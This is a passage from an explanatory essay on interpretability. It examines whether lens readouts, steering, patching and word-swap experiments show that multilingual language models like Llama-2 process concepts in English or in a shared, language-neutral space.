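| Random differences between states | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The gap is small, but it appeared for contrasting prompts in all six models tested. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 for the true features and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from them.

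At Nanda's suggestion, they then applied the test to the J-lens in Qwen3.6-27B. Ferreira da Silva describes the experiment in a short post. They edited states at layer 36 of 64, using 100 pairs of Chinese words drawn from a pool of 1,200. Directions from contrasting prompts again behaved like features, but the J-lens directions did not. The researchers concluded that the J-lens directions are not aligned with the model's features and that the model's error correction does not favour them.

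The result lowers Ferreira da Silva's trust in the J-lens, but it also lowers his trust in the test, because the J-lens otherwise seems to work well. There are good reasons to doubt the test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that activation plateaus may reflect general robustness, and that models may correct errors without having fixed feature directions. Preliminary searches for directions with a high $p$ also turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

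Partial alignment could explain why the swaps work anyway. In the toy network, even directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave a $p$ of only 2.3 to 2.6, so a J-lens direction that overlaps a feature more loosely could be hard to tell from a random one. A swap along such a direction could still move the feature enough to change the answer, but it would also move whatever else the direction overlaps. An ablation would leave much of the feature in place.

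The test is also limited in which words it can use. It makes each pair of directions exactly perpendicular, which distorts them unless they are nearly perpendicular already. Only one pair of English words had a cosine similarity below 0.1, so the researchers relaxed the limit to 0.25 to get enough pairs. They don't know why English was harder than Chinese. The looser limit makes the English test less reliable than the Chinese one, although most of the swaps in Claude and Gemma used English words. Because English word directions overlap, ablating one in Qwen will usually remove part of many others.

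## Do lens readouts show that multilingual models pass through English?

The overlap between word directions matters most when two words mean the same thing. In a multilingual model, "flower" and its Chinese equivalent 花 have separate rows in the unembedding, but a state that represents their shared meaning can score highly on both. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the scores of such equivalents at intermediate layers. In the middle layers, the English word scored higher, even when the question was in French and the answer in Chinese.

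Wendler and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper Award for this work at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. People often cite it as evidence that multilingual models think in English and translate at the end, but the researchers' conclusion was more cautious.

### The Llama-2 experiment

Wendler and colleagues studied Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7% of the training text and Chinese only 0.13%, though that was still about 2.6 billion tokens.

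The prompts had to make the next word obvious and tie it to one language. With Chinese as the target, the translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and ends where its translation should begin. The repetition prompt has the same layout but puts the same Chinese word on both sides of each pair, so the model only has to copy. The cloze prompt, written entirely in Chinese, gives two solved examples and then a definition with its subject missing, such as "a solid mineral material forming part of the surface of the earth", with the answer "rock".

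The researchers decoded the state at the prompt's last token at every layer to get the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English translation. They chose 139 Chinese words that are a single token in both languages. They also used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, many of which take several tokens. For these they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word and dropped words that start with the same token as their English translation.

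By this rule, "f" and "fl" count towards "flower", although "fleur" also starts with them. But the probability of the word in the input language was zero throughout the translation task, so shared beginnings can't explain much of the English signal.

On translation and cloze, the three models gave the same picture. Neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it, and spiked in the last five layers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, the researchers saw three phases:

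| Layers | Uncertainty of the readout | Leading language | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

A uniform distribution over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 15 bits, so the readouts in the first phase are close to noise. The logit lens therefore can't show what the model does to the French word in those 40 layers.

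In the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word, or faster. In German, French and Russian, the English word still came first. Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, behaved like Llama-2.

### Concepts that lie closer to English

Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama-2 translates into English. They based their interpretation on token energy, which measures how much a state points towards any word. To compute it, they divide the state's average squared cosine with the rows of the unembedding by the average squared cosine among those rows, then take the square root. An energy of 20% therefore means that the state's average squared cosine is 4% of a typical word's, and 30% means 9%.

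The rest of the state contributes nothing to the immediate prediction, so the logit lens doesn't show it. The researchers suggest that in the middle layers the model uses this part of the state for information about the context and the target language, and that it works in an abstract "concept space". They think English words lie closer to the concepts because the model has seen so much English, which would make English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

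The token energy figures support this only weakly. Even in the last layers, when the model is about to write a Chinese word with little uncertainty, the energy is just 30%. A low value is therefore normal for Llama-2 and doesn't show that a state is abstract. The researchers also drew a two-dimensional map in which states pass through a cluster of English words before reaching a Chinese one. But they computed the map's distances from the lens's probabilities, so the map isn't independent evidence.

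Whether a state is "closer to English" also depends on the rows of the unembedding. The state itself may be biased towards English, or it may represent a language-neutral concept that aligns better with the English rows than with those of other languages.

### A neutral state can read as English

A small example shows how the second possibility works. It follows a sketch by Wendler and colleagues, in which one axis stands for concepts and another for language. Suppose a state has two coordinates, the amount of the concept "flower" and how strongly the model is set to write Chinese. The row for "flower" is (1, −1) and the row for 花 is (0.8, 1), so the English word expresses the concept slightly more strongly. Ignoring all other words, the logit lens gives:

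| State (concept, Chinese) | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 0) | 15 | 12 | 95% |
| (15, 1) | 14 | 13 | 73% |
| (15, 2) | 13 | 14 | 27% |
| (15, 3) | 12 | 15 | 5% |

The first state favors neither language, yet the lens gives "flower" a probability of 95% because the softmax turns a small lead of 3 points into odds of 20 to 1. In later states, the readout changes from English to Chinese, although the concept stays the same and no translation takes place.

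A model that actually wrote "flower" into its state and then replaced it with 花 would produce much the same curves, so the probabilities alone can't distinguish these two models.

### Row length, volatile tokens and split words

The most direct way for a decoder to favour a language is to give its words longer rows. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, studied this at Alibaba to explain why models sometimes slip into the wrong language. A word's score is

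$$u_w \cdot h = \|h\|\,\|u_w\|\cos(h, u_w),$$

so of two words at the same angle to the state, the one with the longer row scores higher.

Row length can have a large effect on a word's probability in the readout. In the largest Llama-2 model, the normalised states have a length of about 90, and the unembedding rows have an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23. If two words both have a cosine of 0.15 with the state, but one word's row is a standard deviation longer, that word's score is higher by 90 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 3.1. This makes it about 22 times as probable as the other word.

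Zhang and colleagues took the longest 5% of rows in each of five models and calculated what share of each group's tokens were among them. If length were unrelated to language, every share would be about 5%.

| Model | Latin script | Chinese and Japanese | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 5.0% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6.0% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.5% | 6.5% | 0.1% |
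| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 10.7% | 0.1% |

Row length is therefore a plausible explanation when the target language is Russian or Thai, but a poor one for Chinese in most of these models. In Qwen3-8B it would favour Chinese over English. Zhang and colleagues note that it can't explain confusion between English and Chinese. Llama-2 isn't in the table, and Wendler and colleagues don't report its row lengths by language.

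Dividing every score by the length of its row is an easy control. When Zhang and colleagues did this at a point where Qwen3-8B was about to switch language, the wrong-language tokens dropped out of the top ten. The same division would work on lens readouts, but it removes only part of a decoder's bias. In the example above, "flower" still scores higher than 花 for the neutral state after the division, 10.6 to 9.4.

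A related weakness of top-ranked word lists is that they favor tokens whose scores vary a lot from state to state. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and a token must score 4 points above its average to enter the list. A token with a standard deviation of 3 gets there about 9% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 1 about 0.003% of the time. If English tokens' scores vary more than other tokens' scores, a grid will show more English.

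Volatility can't explain the Llama-2 result, because the English word that appeared was the right one. A token that reaches the top through volatility would do so whatever the prompt was about. So the middle layers hold the concept of a flower, and the dispute is only about whether they hold it in English.

Tokenisation is the remaining possible explanation for the English readouts. Llama-2 has a single token for 55% of the French words in the experiment, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. If a word doesn't have its own token, the unembedding matrix has no row that matches its meaning, only rows for its pieces. Wendler and colleagues observe that the English phase seems shorter when a language has its own tokens for the words, as in the Chinese repetition task.

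Splitting words into several tokens probably strengthens the English signal in some languages, but it can't be the whole cause. Only one of the 99 Estonian words tested was a single token, yet on the repetition task the Estonian word overtook the English one in the middle layers, much as in Chinese. English also led on the Chinese translation and cloze tasks, where every word was a single token.

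*Getting More from Less* (2024) reports that target words which share a first token with English introduce errors, and that Qwen1.5, a model not centred on English, showed no English output in its middle layers.

### Models trained on more Japanese

If the English signal came only from the method, it should appear in every model. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this with 166 words in Japanese, Chinese, English and French on three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp. Swallow is Llama-2 trained on a further 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese.

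On Japanese prompts, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to English, and Swallow's decoded to a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp's middle layers decoded mostly to Japanese on repetition and cloze tasks, with almost no English. They also decoded more to Japanese when the target language was Chinese, and more to English when it was French.

A follow-up, *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covered eight models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. On cloze prompts, the models that began as English models mostly still favoured English, while those that were trained on two languages from the start mostly favoured the specialised language. The exception was the French model Lucie, probably because some of the English test words are also French.

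In translation, readouts from the bilingual models often showed a language close to the source first, then one close to the target, then the target itself. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reports a similar tendency toward related languages in a model with more balanced multilingual training.

These results show that the logit lens does not always give English, and that recent Japanese training has a limited effect. Including Llama-2's original training data, only about 4% of Swallow's training text was Japanese, and about 86% was English.

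Comparing Llama-2 with Swallow and LLM-jp doesn't show whether the states or the decoder changed, because training on Japanese changes both. The vocabularies also differ, with 32,000 tokens in Llama-2, 43,176 in Swallow and 96,867 in LLM-jp. When Llama-2 translates the French "préparation" into Chinese, the expected first token is one byte of a character's encoding, which thousands of characters share. The lens instead decodes the middle layers as "prepar", which has its own row in the decoder. There is little reason to expect a state representing preparation to lie near the byte's row until the model is about to write that byte.

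The scoring adds to this problem because Zhong and colleagues multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens to get the word's probability. If each token gets 0.5, a two-token word scores 0.25 and a six-token word scores 0.016. A two-character Japanese word can take six byte tokens, so Llama-2's low scores for Japanese may partly reflect how many tokens the words take.

A cleaner test would swap the decoders. Swallow is based on Llama-2, so one could decode Swallow's states with Llama-2's unembedding, and Llama-2's states with Swallow's, for words in both vocabularies. If Swallow's states favored Japanese under either unembedding, the preference would come from the model's computation. Neither study reports this test.

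The 2024 experiments give some support to the idea of separate concept and language coordinates. Zhong and colleagues averaged the difference between Swallow's states at layers 26 and 40 over 30 pairs of English and Japanese words. Adding this average to the state at layer 26 changed the top words from English to Japanese, and most of the difference lay in a few coordinates. The neutral state in the example behaves the same way when its language coordinate grows. But a model that stored English words and then applied a general shift to Japanese would give the same result.

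Questions whose answers differ between countries give evidence that is harder to attribute to the decoder. When Llama-2 was asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan, its middle layers decoded to "September" or "nine", and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. A decoder that prefers English words might turn the Japanese for April into "April", but it shouldn't turn it into "September".

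This was a single question, but the follow-up used 49, asked in several languages, with "our country" in place of a country's name. Llama-2's middle layers consistently favoured the American answer, written in English, while the specialised models did not when asked in their own language. Llama-2's middle layers therefore seem to default to American content as well as to English.

### Would a tuned lens or a J-lens settle it?

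Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the model's final output from intermediate states. On a Chinese prompt, it would decode Chinese even if the intermediate state were closer to English, hiding the signal they were looking for.

If a tuned lens trained on multilingual text showed Chinese in the middle layers, it would be unclear whether the Chinese came from the model or from the lens's translator. But if it still showed English, that would be better evidence than the logit lens gives that the model passes through English, because training would have pushed the translator toward Chinese. The training text would have to include plenty of Chinese, since a translator trained almost entirely on English has little reason to learn Chinese words.

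*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schuetze, 2025) uses the tuned lens on English-centric models, but to study the points at which they switch into an unwanted language.

The J-lens has a different weakness here. Suppose the later layers express the concept "flower" in the language of the text. The derivative of the English word's final score with respect to the concept is 1 in English text and 0 elsewhere, and the derivative for the Chinese word is 1 only in Chinese text. Averaged over Llama-2's training mix, these derivatives are 0.897 and 0.0013. For a language-neutral state with 15 units of the concept, the J-lens would give "flower" a score of about 13.5 and 花 a score of about 0.02.

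So a J-lens fitted to mostly English text could decode a language-neutral concept as English more strongly than the logit lens does. The J-lens does better than the logit lens on multilingual prompts, a result Nanda's team replicated, but that doesn't remove its bias towards the language of the fitting text. One could measure this bias by fitting one J-lens to English text and another to Chinese text, then comparing their readouts of the same states.

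### Ordinary sentences and step-by-step reasoning

The word lists in these experiments are mostly nouns, and the pattern is weaker for other parts of speech. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applied the logit lens to models as they continued ordinary sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Aya-23-35B and Llama-3.1-70B seldom routed prepositions and determiners through English, according to *do language models think in english*, a blog summary of the paper.

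This counts against the explanation that the decoder favours common English tokens, because "the" and "of" are among the most common. It fits the idea of a concept space, since a preposition carries little meaning that a model could store separately from the language. It also means that "the model passes through English" is too broad a description of how the model processes a whole sentence.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, question on different grounds whether models pass through English. They point to tasks on which models do better in another language than in English. That would be surprising if every answer depended on a translation into English, but it is compatible with shared concepts that lie somewhat closer to English words than to words in other languages.

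Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that a reasoning model's internal predictions develop in much the same way across languages and broadly as they do in English. They take this to suggest an English-centred pathway, but a pathway that belongs to no language would also look the same in all of them. To single out English, they would have to show that predictions in the other languages develop more like those in English than like one another.

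If a model is about to reason in English, lens readouts taken at the start of its written reasoning should show English anyway. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) decoded the first token of the reasoning in three models and found that Qwen-3 moved to English at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese. The study could only sort tokens into English and non-English, because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters, and it describes the logit lens as suggestive evidence.

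### Latin letters that aren't English

Some studies sum probability by script instead of tracking one word, so their results depend on vocabulary size. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) decoded translations from English into several languages. With Norwegian Nynorsk as the target, tokens in Latin script had about 0.50 of the probability up to layer 15, 0.81 at layer 17 and 0.94 at layer 19. The share on English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22 and fell back to 0.03 by layer 33. With Russian as the target, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 0.05–0.10 until layer 23 and reached 0.97 at layer 33.

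The early figure of 0.50 probably doesn't reflect anything about the model. Latin-script tokens make up 62% of Qwen3's vocabulary, for example, so a readout that spread its probability evenly would already look mostly Latin. The later rise is more informative. *Language Defaults Before Content* interprets it as a default towards English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, and reports that patching supports this. But all of these translations were from English, so some of the English in the readouts may come from the prompt. Llama-2's detour through English is better evidence on this point because it also appeared when neither the source nor the target was English.

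Latin-script tokens also aren't always English. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy words from one writing system into another. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the middle-to-upper layers showed "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell the word's sound, *kaduva*, in Latin letters. A count by script would record these readouts as Latin, and a reader might mistake them for English.

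Gurgurov and colleagues measured how common this is by computing the share of generation steps at which a correct romanised piece had a probability above 0.1. They averaged this share over about 130 words for each of five target scripts, in five Llama and Aya models. Romanised pieces appeared at a noticeable rate in the upper layers for every target script, and more often than in earlier work on translation, repetition and cloze tasks.

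A general preference for Latin tokens can't produce this result, because the pieces have to match the particular word. The states must hold information about how the word sounds. But the vocabulary affects how that information appears in the readout. Newer tokenisers such as Llama-3's split Devanagari characters into bytes, while a syllable like "ka" has its own Latin token. A state that holds the syllable in no particular script would therefore naturally decode as "ka".

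The study also looked only at the last ten layers, where romanised pieces were already visible in its examples, so it can't show when the sound first becomes available. Gurgurov and colleagues treat the lens result as "a decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence", and they base their causal claims about script on steering and patching attention heads.

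## Do interventions show that multilingual models think in English?

Lens readouts can't show whether Llama-2 works in English or uses concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words. Interventions can provide more evidence because they change what the later layers receive. Researchers have moved concepts between prompts in different languages, steered models with vectors from text in different languages, and swapped English words inside prompts in other languages.

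### Three hypotheses

Schut, Gal and Farquhar, in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, set out three possibilities:

- **English as the working language**: the model turns content into English (or whichever language dominated its training), works on that, and translates at the end.
- **Shared concepts**: the model represents "cat" and "chat" in the same way, and the result belongs to neither language even if a lens decodes it as English.
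- **Separate processing**: the model handles each language with its own representations.

They make different predictions for some interventions and the same prediction for others:

| Intervention | English as the working language | Shared concepts | Separate processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average a concept over several languages and insert the result into a prompt | works | works | fails |
| Swap English words' lens directions in a Chinese prompt | works | works | fails |
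| Steer Chinese text with a vector from English text or from Chinese text | English works better | equal, if both vectors are equally clean | Chinese works better |
| Translate French "printemps" (the season) into Chinese, when English "spring" also means a metal coil | the coil interferes | no interference | no interference |

Most of the published evidence concerns the top two rows, which can only rule out separate processing.

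### Moving a concept between prompts

All four researchers behind the lens study of Llama-2 took part in a follow-up that used patching. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama-2-7B pairs of translation prompts, each with five worked examples. In their illustration, one prompt asks for the Italian for a German word meaning "book", and the other asks for the Chinese for a French word meaning "lemon". They copied the hidden state at the last token of the Italian prompt into the same place in the Chinese prompt, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs, the model's answer depended on the layer:

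| Layer copied (of 32) | Answer the model favours |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬, "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | *limone*, "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | *libro*, "book" in Italian |

So the last token's state carries the output language by layer 12 and the concept a few layers later. This counts against the simplest version of the English hypothesis, in which the model computes the English answer and only then selects the output language. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order when multilingual models recall facts, so the order may depend on the task.

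A model with separate processing could produce the same table by working out both languages and then translating that pair. To test this, Dumas and colleagues patched the state at the token of the word to be translated, instead of at the last token. They ran five prompts for the same concept, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged the five states. They inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt at one layer and every layer after it.

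The model gave the Chinese word for the inserted concept with high probability when the insertion of the averaged state began at layer 15 or earlier. This suggests that the languages don't each keep their own version of a concept, because the average would then be a blend that no translation step could use. The probability was also higher than with a state from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the gain seems to come from mixing languages, which the researchers compare to a majority vote.

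This result is slightly weaker because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the answer word itself. A second experiment avoids this problem by inserting averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition in French, with no French among the source prompts. The definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when prompted normally, or slightly closer.

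Averaging also improved translation in five other models, including Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained to be multilingual. However, the concepts were simple. Dumas and colleagues didn't test words that other languages lack, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

This is strong evidence against separate processing for simple words, but it doesn't distinguish the other two hypotheses. Suppose the state for concept $C$ in language $l$ is a sum of two parts:

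$$h_{C,l} = z_C + z_l.$$

If languages share concepts, the average of the states from five languages is $z_C$ plus a mixture of five language parts, so it keeps the concept. If the model instead turned every word into English, all five states would be $z_C + z_{\text{English}}$, and their average would be that same state, which also keeps the concept.

### Steering with vectors from different languages

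Schut and colleagues ran experiments to answer this remaining question. They first applied the logit lens and had GPT-4o judge whether the decoded words included an English equivalent or close synonym of each generated word. For Mandarin output, GPT-4o found one for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four.

They then tried to steer the same models towards a topic. Their dataset has 72 target words, each with ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts (such as "She took a") in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. To build each topic vector, they took the average state on sentences about the topic and subtracted the average state on other sentences. They also added a second vector for the output language. They counted steering as successful if the output contained the target word and didn't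 collapse into repetition.

Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

That argument assumes that the vectors estimate their concepts equally well in every language, which is doubtful. The models were trained on far more English, and English words take fewer tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, the dataset's words average 1.39 tokens in English, 1.80 in Mandarin and 2.03 to 2.12 in the other three languages. An English vector may therefore be a better estimate of a language-neutral concept. Schut and colleagues also found that English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer.

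The vectors' similarity gives a way to check. Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Suppose each vector consists of a part that all languages share plus a leftover, and the leftovers are unrelated to one another. Depending on whether English has a leftover of its own, the vectors' cosines with the shared part would be:

| | English vector | One other language's vector | Average of the four others |
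|---|---|---|---|
| English has a leftover like the rest | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| English has no leftover | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

If the English vector has a language-specific part, as the other languages' vectors do, the average of the Dutch, French, German and Mandarin vectors should steer better than the English vector. If it has none, the English vector should still steer better, and the vectors for any two other languages should have a cosine of only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Schut and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.8 for topic vectors across languages, which looks more like the first case. But that is one rounded figure for many pairs of languages, so steering with the four-language average would be a better test.

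Their last experiment mixed the states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch. As they changed the proportions, the language of the answer changed, while accuracy stayed roughly between the models' accuracies in the two languages. The models tended to answer in English. This is consistent with models that represent the fact in a form shared across languages, represent the language separately, and are biased towards writing in English.

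In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test and found that steering with English words worked about as well as steering with words in the language of the text. They had Llama-3 continue 1,000 opening passages in Spanish and 1,000 in Chinese. To change the sentiment, they added the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad", or between the states for the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words. Neither method did much harm to fluency or relevance, and Llama-2 gave very similar results.

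The two tasks differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Schut and colleagues counted a success only if the model wrote one particular word, while Wu and colleagues needed only a change in sentiment, which a model can express with many words. The first task therefore depends more on how well a vector specifies a word. Equal steering is expected if languages share concepts, but it is also compatible with the model working in English if the model had already turned "Bueno" and "Malo" into English by the layer where the researchers took their states.

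Wu and colleagues also used English words to edit how models process arithmetic and code. When Llama-3 and Llama-2 completed sums such as "4=1+3", the researchers subtracted the state for "three" from the state for "two" and added the result at the plus sign. This made the models write "2" instead of "3" and then correct the sum with "+1". At the best strength, it worked on more than 90% of 846 sums. A similar edit, using the difference between the output directions for "start" and "end", made Llama-2 add a starting value to a Python function call in up to 67% of 159 cases. These edits show that vectors derived from English words can change how the models process numerals and code. The researchers used only English words, so the results don't show whether French or Chinese words would have worked as well.

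### Swapping English words in a Chinese prompt

Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also tried J-lens swaps of English words on a Chinese prompt. Swaps are an especially poor way to separate English from concepts shared across languages, so a changed Chinese answer would not establish that the model was using the English word.

We can extend the earlier flower example with a coordinate for "tree", so that a state holds the amounts of "flower", "tree" and "write Chinese". The English directions are (1, 0, −1) for "flower" and (0, 1, −1) for "tree", and the Chinese directions are (0.8, 0, 1) for 花 and (0, 0.8, 1) for 树. A language-neutral state for a flower is (10, 0, 0), which the lens again decodes as English.

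The two directions in each pair have equal length, so a swap depends only on which way their difference points, as with France and Paris. The difference is (−1, 1, 0) for the English pair and (−0.8, 0.8, 0) for the Chinese pair. These point the same way, so either swap turns the state into (0, 10, 0).

The same is true if the model has stored the English word, as (10, 0, −10), since both swaps then give (0, 10, −10). An English swap that works on a Chinese prompt is therefore evidence against separate processing, in which English directions would play no part in Chinese text, but it isn't evidence that the model works in English. If English swaps worked better than Chinese ones, that could again be because a lens fitted mostly to English text estimates English directions more accurately.

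Nanda raises related doubts in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. He expects a word and its translation to have quite similar directions that differ mainly by a language vector, which is the structure in this example. He also suspects that longer unembedding rows may favour English words in top-ranked lists. He still thinks the work suggests that the model represents things in English by default, though he guesses that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English. He calls the multilingual results "mildly interesting" and doesn't think the paper's main claims depend on them.

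### Where the languages separate

Several studies tracing individual model components suggest that languages share a network's middle layers and differ mostly in its first and last layers. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the features that lead from a prompt to an answer. According to the programmer Simon Willison's post *27th March 2025* (2025), the study found that the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits.

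According to a blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the features specific to one language lay mostly near the input and output, while the middle layers held more abstract ones. Haiku shared more of its features between languages than smaller models did. The researchers could separately change the operation (from antonym to synonym), the word it applied to (from "small" to "hot") or the language. The review also mentions that an edit could need about four times a feature's usual activation, which makes it less certain that the model normally works this way.

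As with patching, the ability to change a word's language without changing its meaning is evidence against separate processing for each language. But the same edit would also work in a model that stored the answer in English and translated it afterwards.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) used similar tools on models trained on different mixtures of languages. It reports nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific decoding in later layers. The study is useful because the researchers controlled the training mixture, which outsiders can't do with Llama or Claude.

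Grammar may work differently from vocabulary. Schut and colleagues found that prepositions and determiners seldom passed through English in their lens readings, and they suggest that models process such words in the language of the prompt. However, *The Same but Different*, which compares English and Chinese in multilingual and monolingual models, reports evidence that models use the same circuit for a grammatical process that both languages have. Both results can be right, because a model could use one mechanism for plural agreement in every language without producing an English "the" as an intermediate step toward a French "le".

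The preference for English may also come partly from the output stage. Gurgurov and colleagues, whose lens readouts showed sounds spelled out in Latin letters, also changed the script a model writes in. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching five attention heads in the later layers with states from Hindi in Devanagari made the model write Devanagari instead of Latin letters. This always worked when they patched throughout generation, and 36% of the time when they patched only the first token. For the switch from Devanagari to Latin letters, no small set of heads stood out, and single heads had much weaker effects.

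They also built a script vector from Hindi and Arabic alone. Adding it in one direction converted output in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and other scripts into Latin letters. Adding it in the other direction had no single target, and Polish output sometimes drifted into Cyrillic and French output into Arabic script. Latin letters therefore behave like a default that the model leaves only when a specific mechanism triggers a switch. The experiments concern script, not meaning, but English could similarly be a default for writing even if the earlier computation isn't done in English.

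### What "think in English" means

Much of the dispute is about wording. Schut and colleagues conclude that models make key decisions "in a representation space closest to English", and they present this as contesting Wendler and colleagues. But Wendler and colleagues had concluded almost the same thing, that Llama-2 uses a concept space closer to English than to other languages.

Other researchers use these terms differently. Wu and colleagues say that the dominant language "scaffolds" a shared hub, meaning that the logit lens can partly interpret the hub in that language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* uses "pivot language" for representations that are nearly identical across languages, which Dumas and colleagues would call language-agnostic.

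The studies agree that, for simple content words, the middle layers use a representation that several languages share, and the later layers express it in the language of the text. They also agree that in models trained mostly on English, this representation decodes as English. "Thinking in English" is accurate if it means only this, but the phrase also suggests that the model composes English sentences internally, which none of these experiments shows.

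Schut and colleagues reconcile these findings by suggesting that a model may encode a concept in several ways and use only one of them when it writes. Patching a single word could then reveal a language-neutral encoding, while open-ended generation relies on an English one. They also point out that translating one word puts most of the probability on one token, while continuing a sentence leaves many options. Running the averaging and steering experiments on the same prompts would show whether the task explains the difference.

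If nothing is left of the English steering vector for a topic after the shared direction is removed, then the English and shared directions are the same vector. Whether to call that vector English or language-neutral is then a matter of naming, and steering with it can't settle the question.

### A test with double meanings

The claim that multilingual models think in English is more substantive if it predicts that peculiarities of English affect answers in other languages. Lens results on questions about "our country" suggested this might happen, since Llama-2's middle layers favoured American answers, but American content isn't a feature of the English language. Words with two unrelated meanings in English provide a better test.

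English uses "spring" for both the season and the metal coil, while French has *printemps* and *ressort*, and Chinese has 春天 and 弹簧. If a model translates *printemps* into Chinese by way of the English word, it should give some probability to 弹簧, the coil. If it uses concepts shared across languages instead, 弹簧 should be no more likely than the word for any unrelated object.

German serves as a control because *Feder* means both a feather and a coil. A model trained mostly on English shouldn't confuse the two when it translates the French *plume* (feather) into Chinese. If it did, something other than English would be causing the confusion.

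Researchers could strengthen the test with an intervention. They could take the state for the English word "spring", without context to indicate its meaning, and insert it at the token for *printemps* in the layers where the lens shows "spring". If the model had already converted the French word into that English word, the insertion should change little. If the French state represented only the season, inserting the ambiguous state should make 弹簧 (a coil spring) more likely. As with other patches, the insertion has to happen before attention carries the word's information to the last token, by about layer 15 in Llama-2-7B.

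The same test on a model trained mainly on Chinese would show whether the effect follows the training data. Wu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Baichuan-2, a Chinese-dominant model, decoded to Chinese while it processed English text, but their steering experiments used English-dominant models. In Chinese, 杜鹃 means both a cuckoo and an azalea. If Baichuan-2 works in Chinese, translating the French *coucou* into English should leak some probability to "azalea". If Chinese models mix the two languages, as Nanda guesses, both 杜鹃 and "spring" should cause leaks.

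Even if tests found that the ambiguity of English words doesn't leak into other languages, the model could still be thinking in English. It might use an English word whose meaning the context has already settled, such as "spring" where it can only mean the season. But if every language leads to that representation and it carries none of the English word's ambiguity, there is no substantive difference between calling it an English word and calling it a shared concept.

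## Can a layer-by-layer readout be read as the model's thoughts?

Saying that a model thinks in English treats the words in a lens grid as something like thoughts. This can mean two different things, as an arithmetic prompt shows. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completes with 49. In the J-lens readouts at the last token, 21 reaches first place around layer 71 of 100, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

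If the prediction trajectory is a guess about the next word that each layer improves (an idea called iterative inference), then 21 and 42 are wrong guesses that the model later corrects. If the trajectory is instead a record of the concepts the model is working with, they are correct intermediate results, and there is no reason to expect them to match the next word. Evidence for one view therefore often doesn't support the other.

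### The trajectory as a belief

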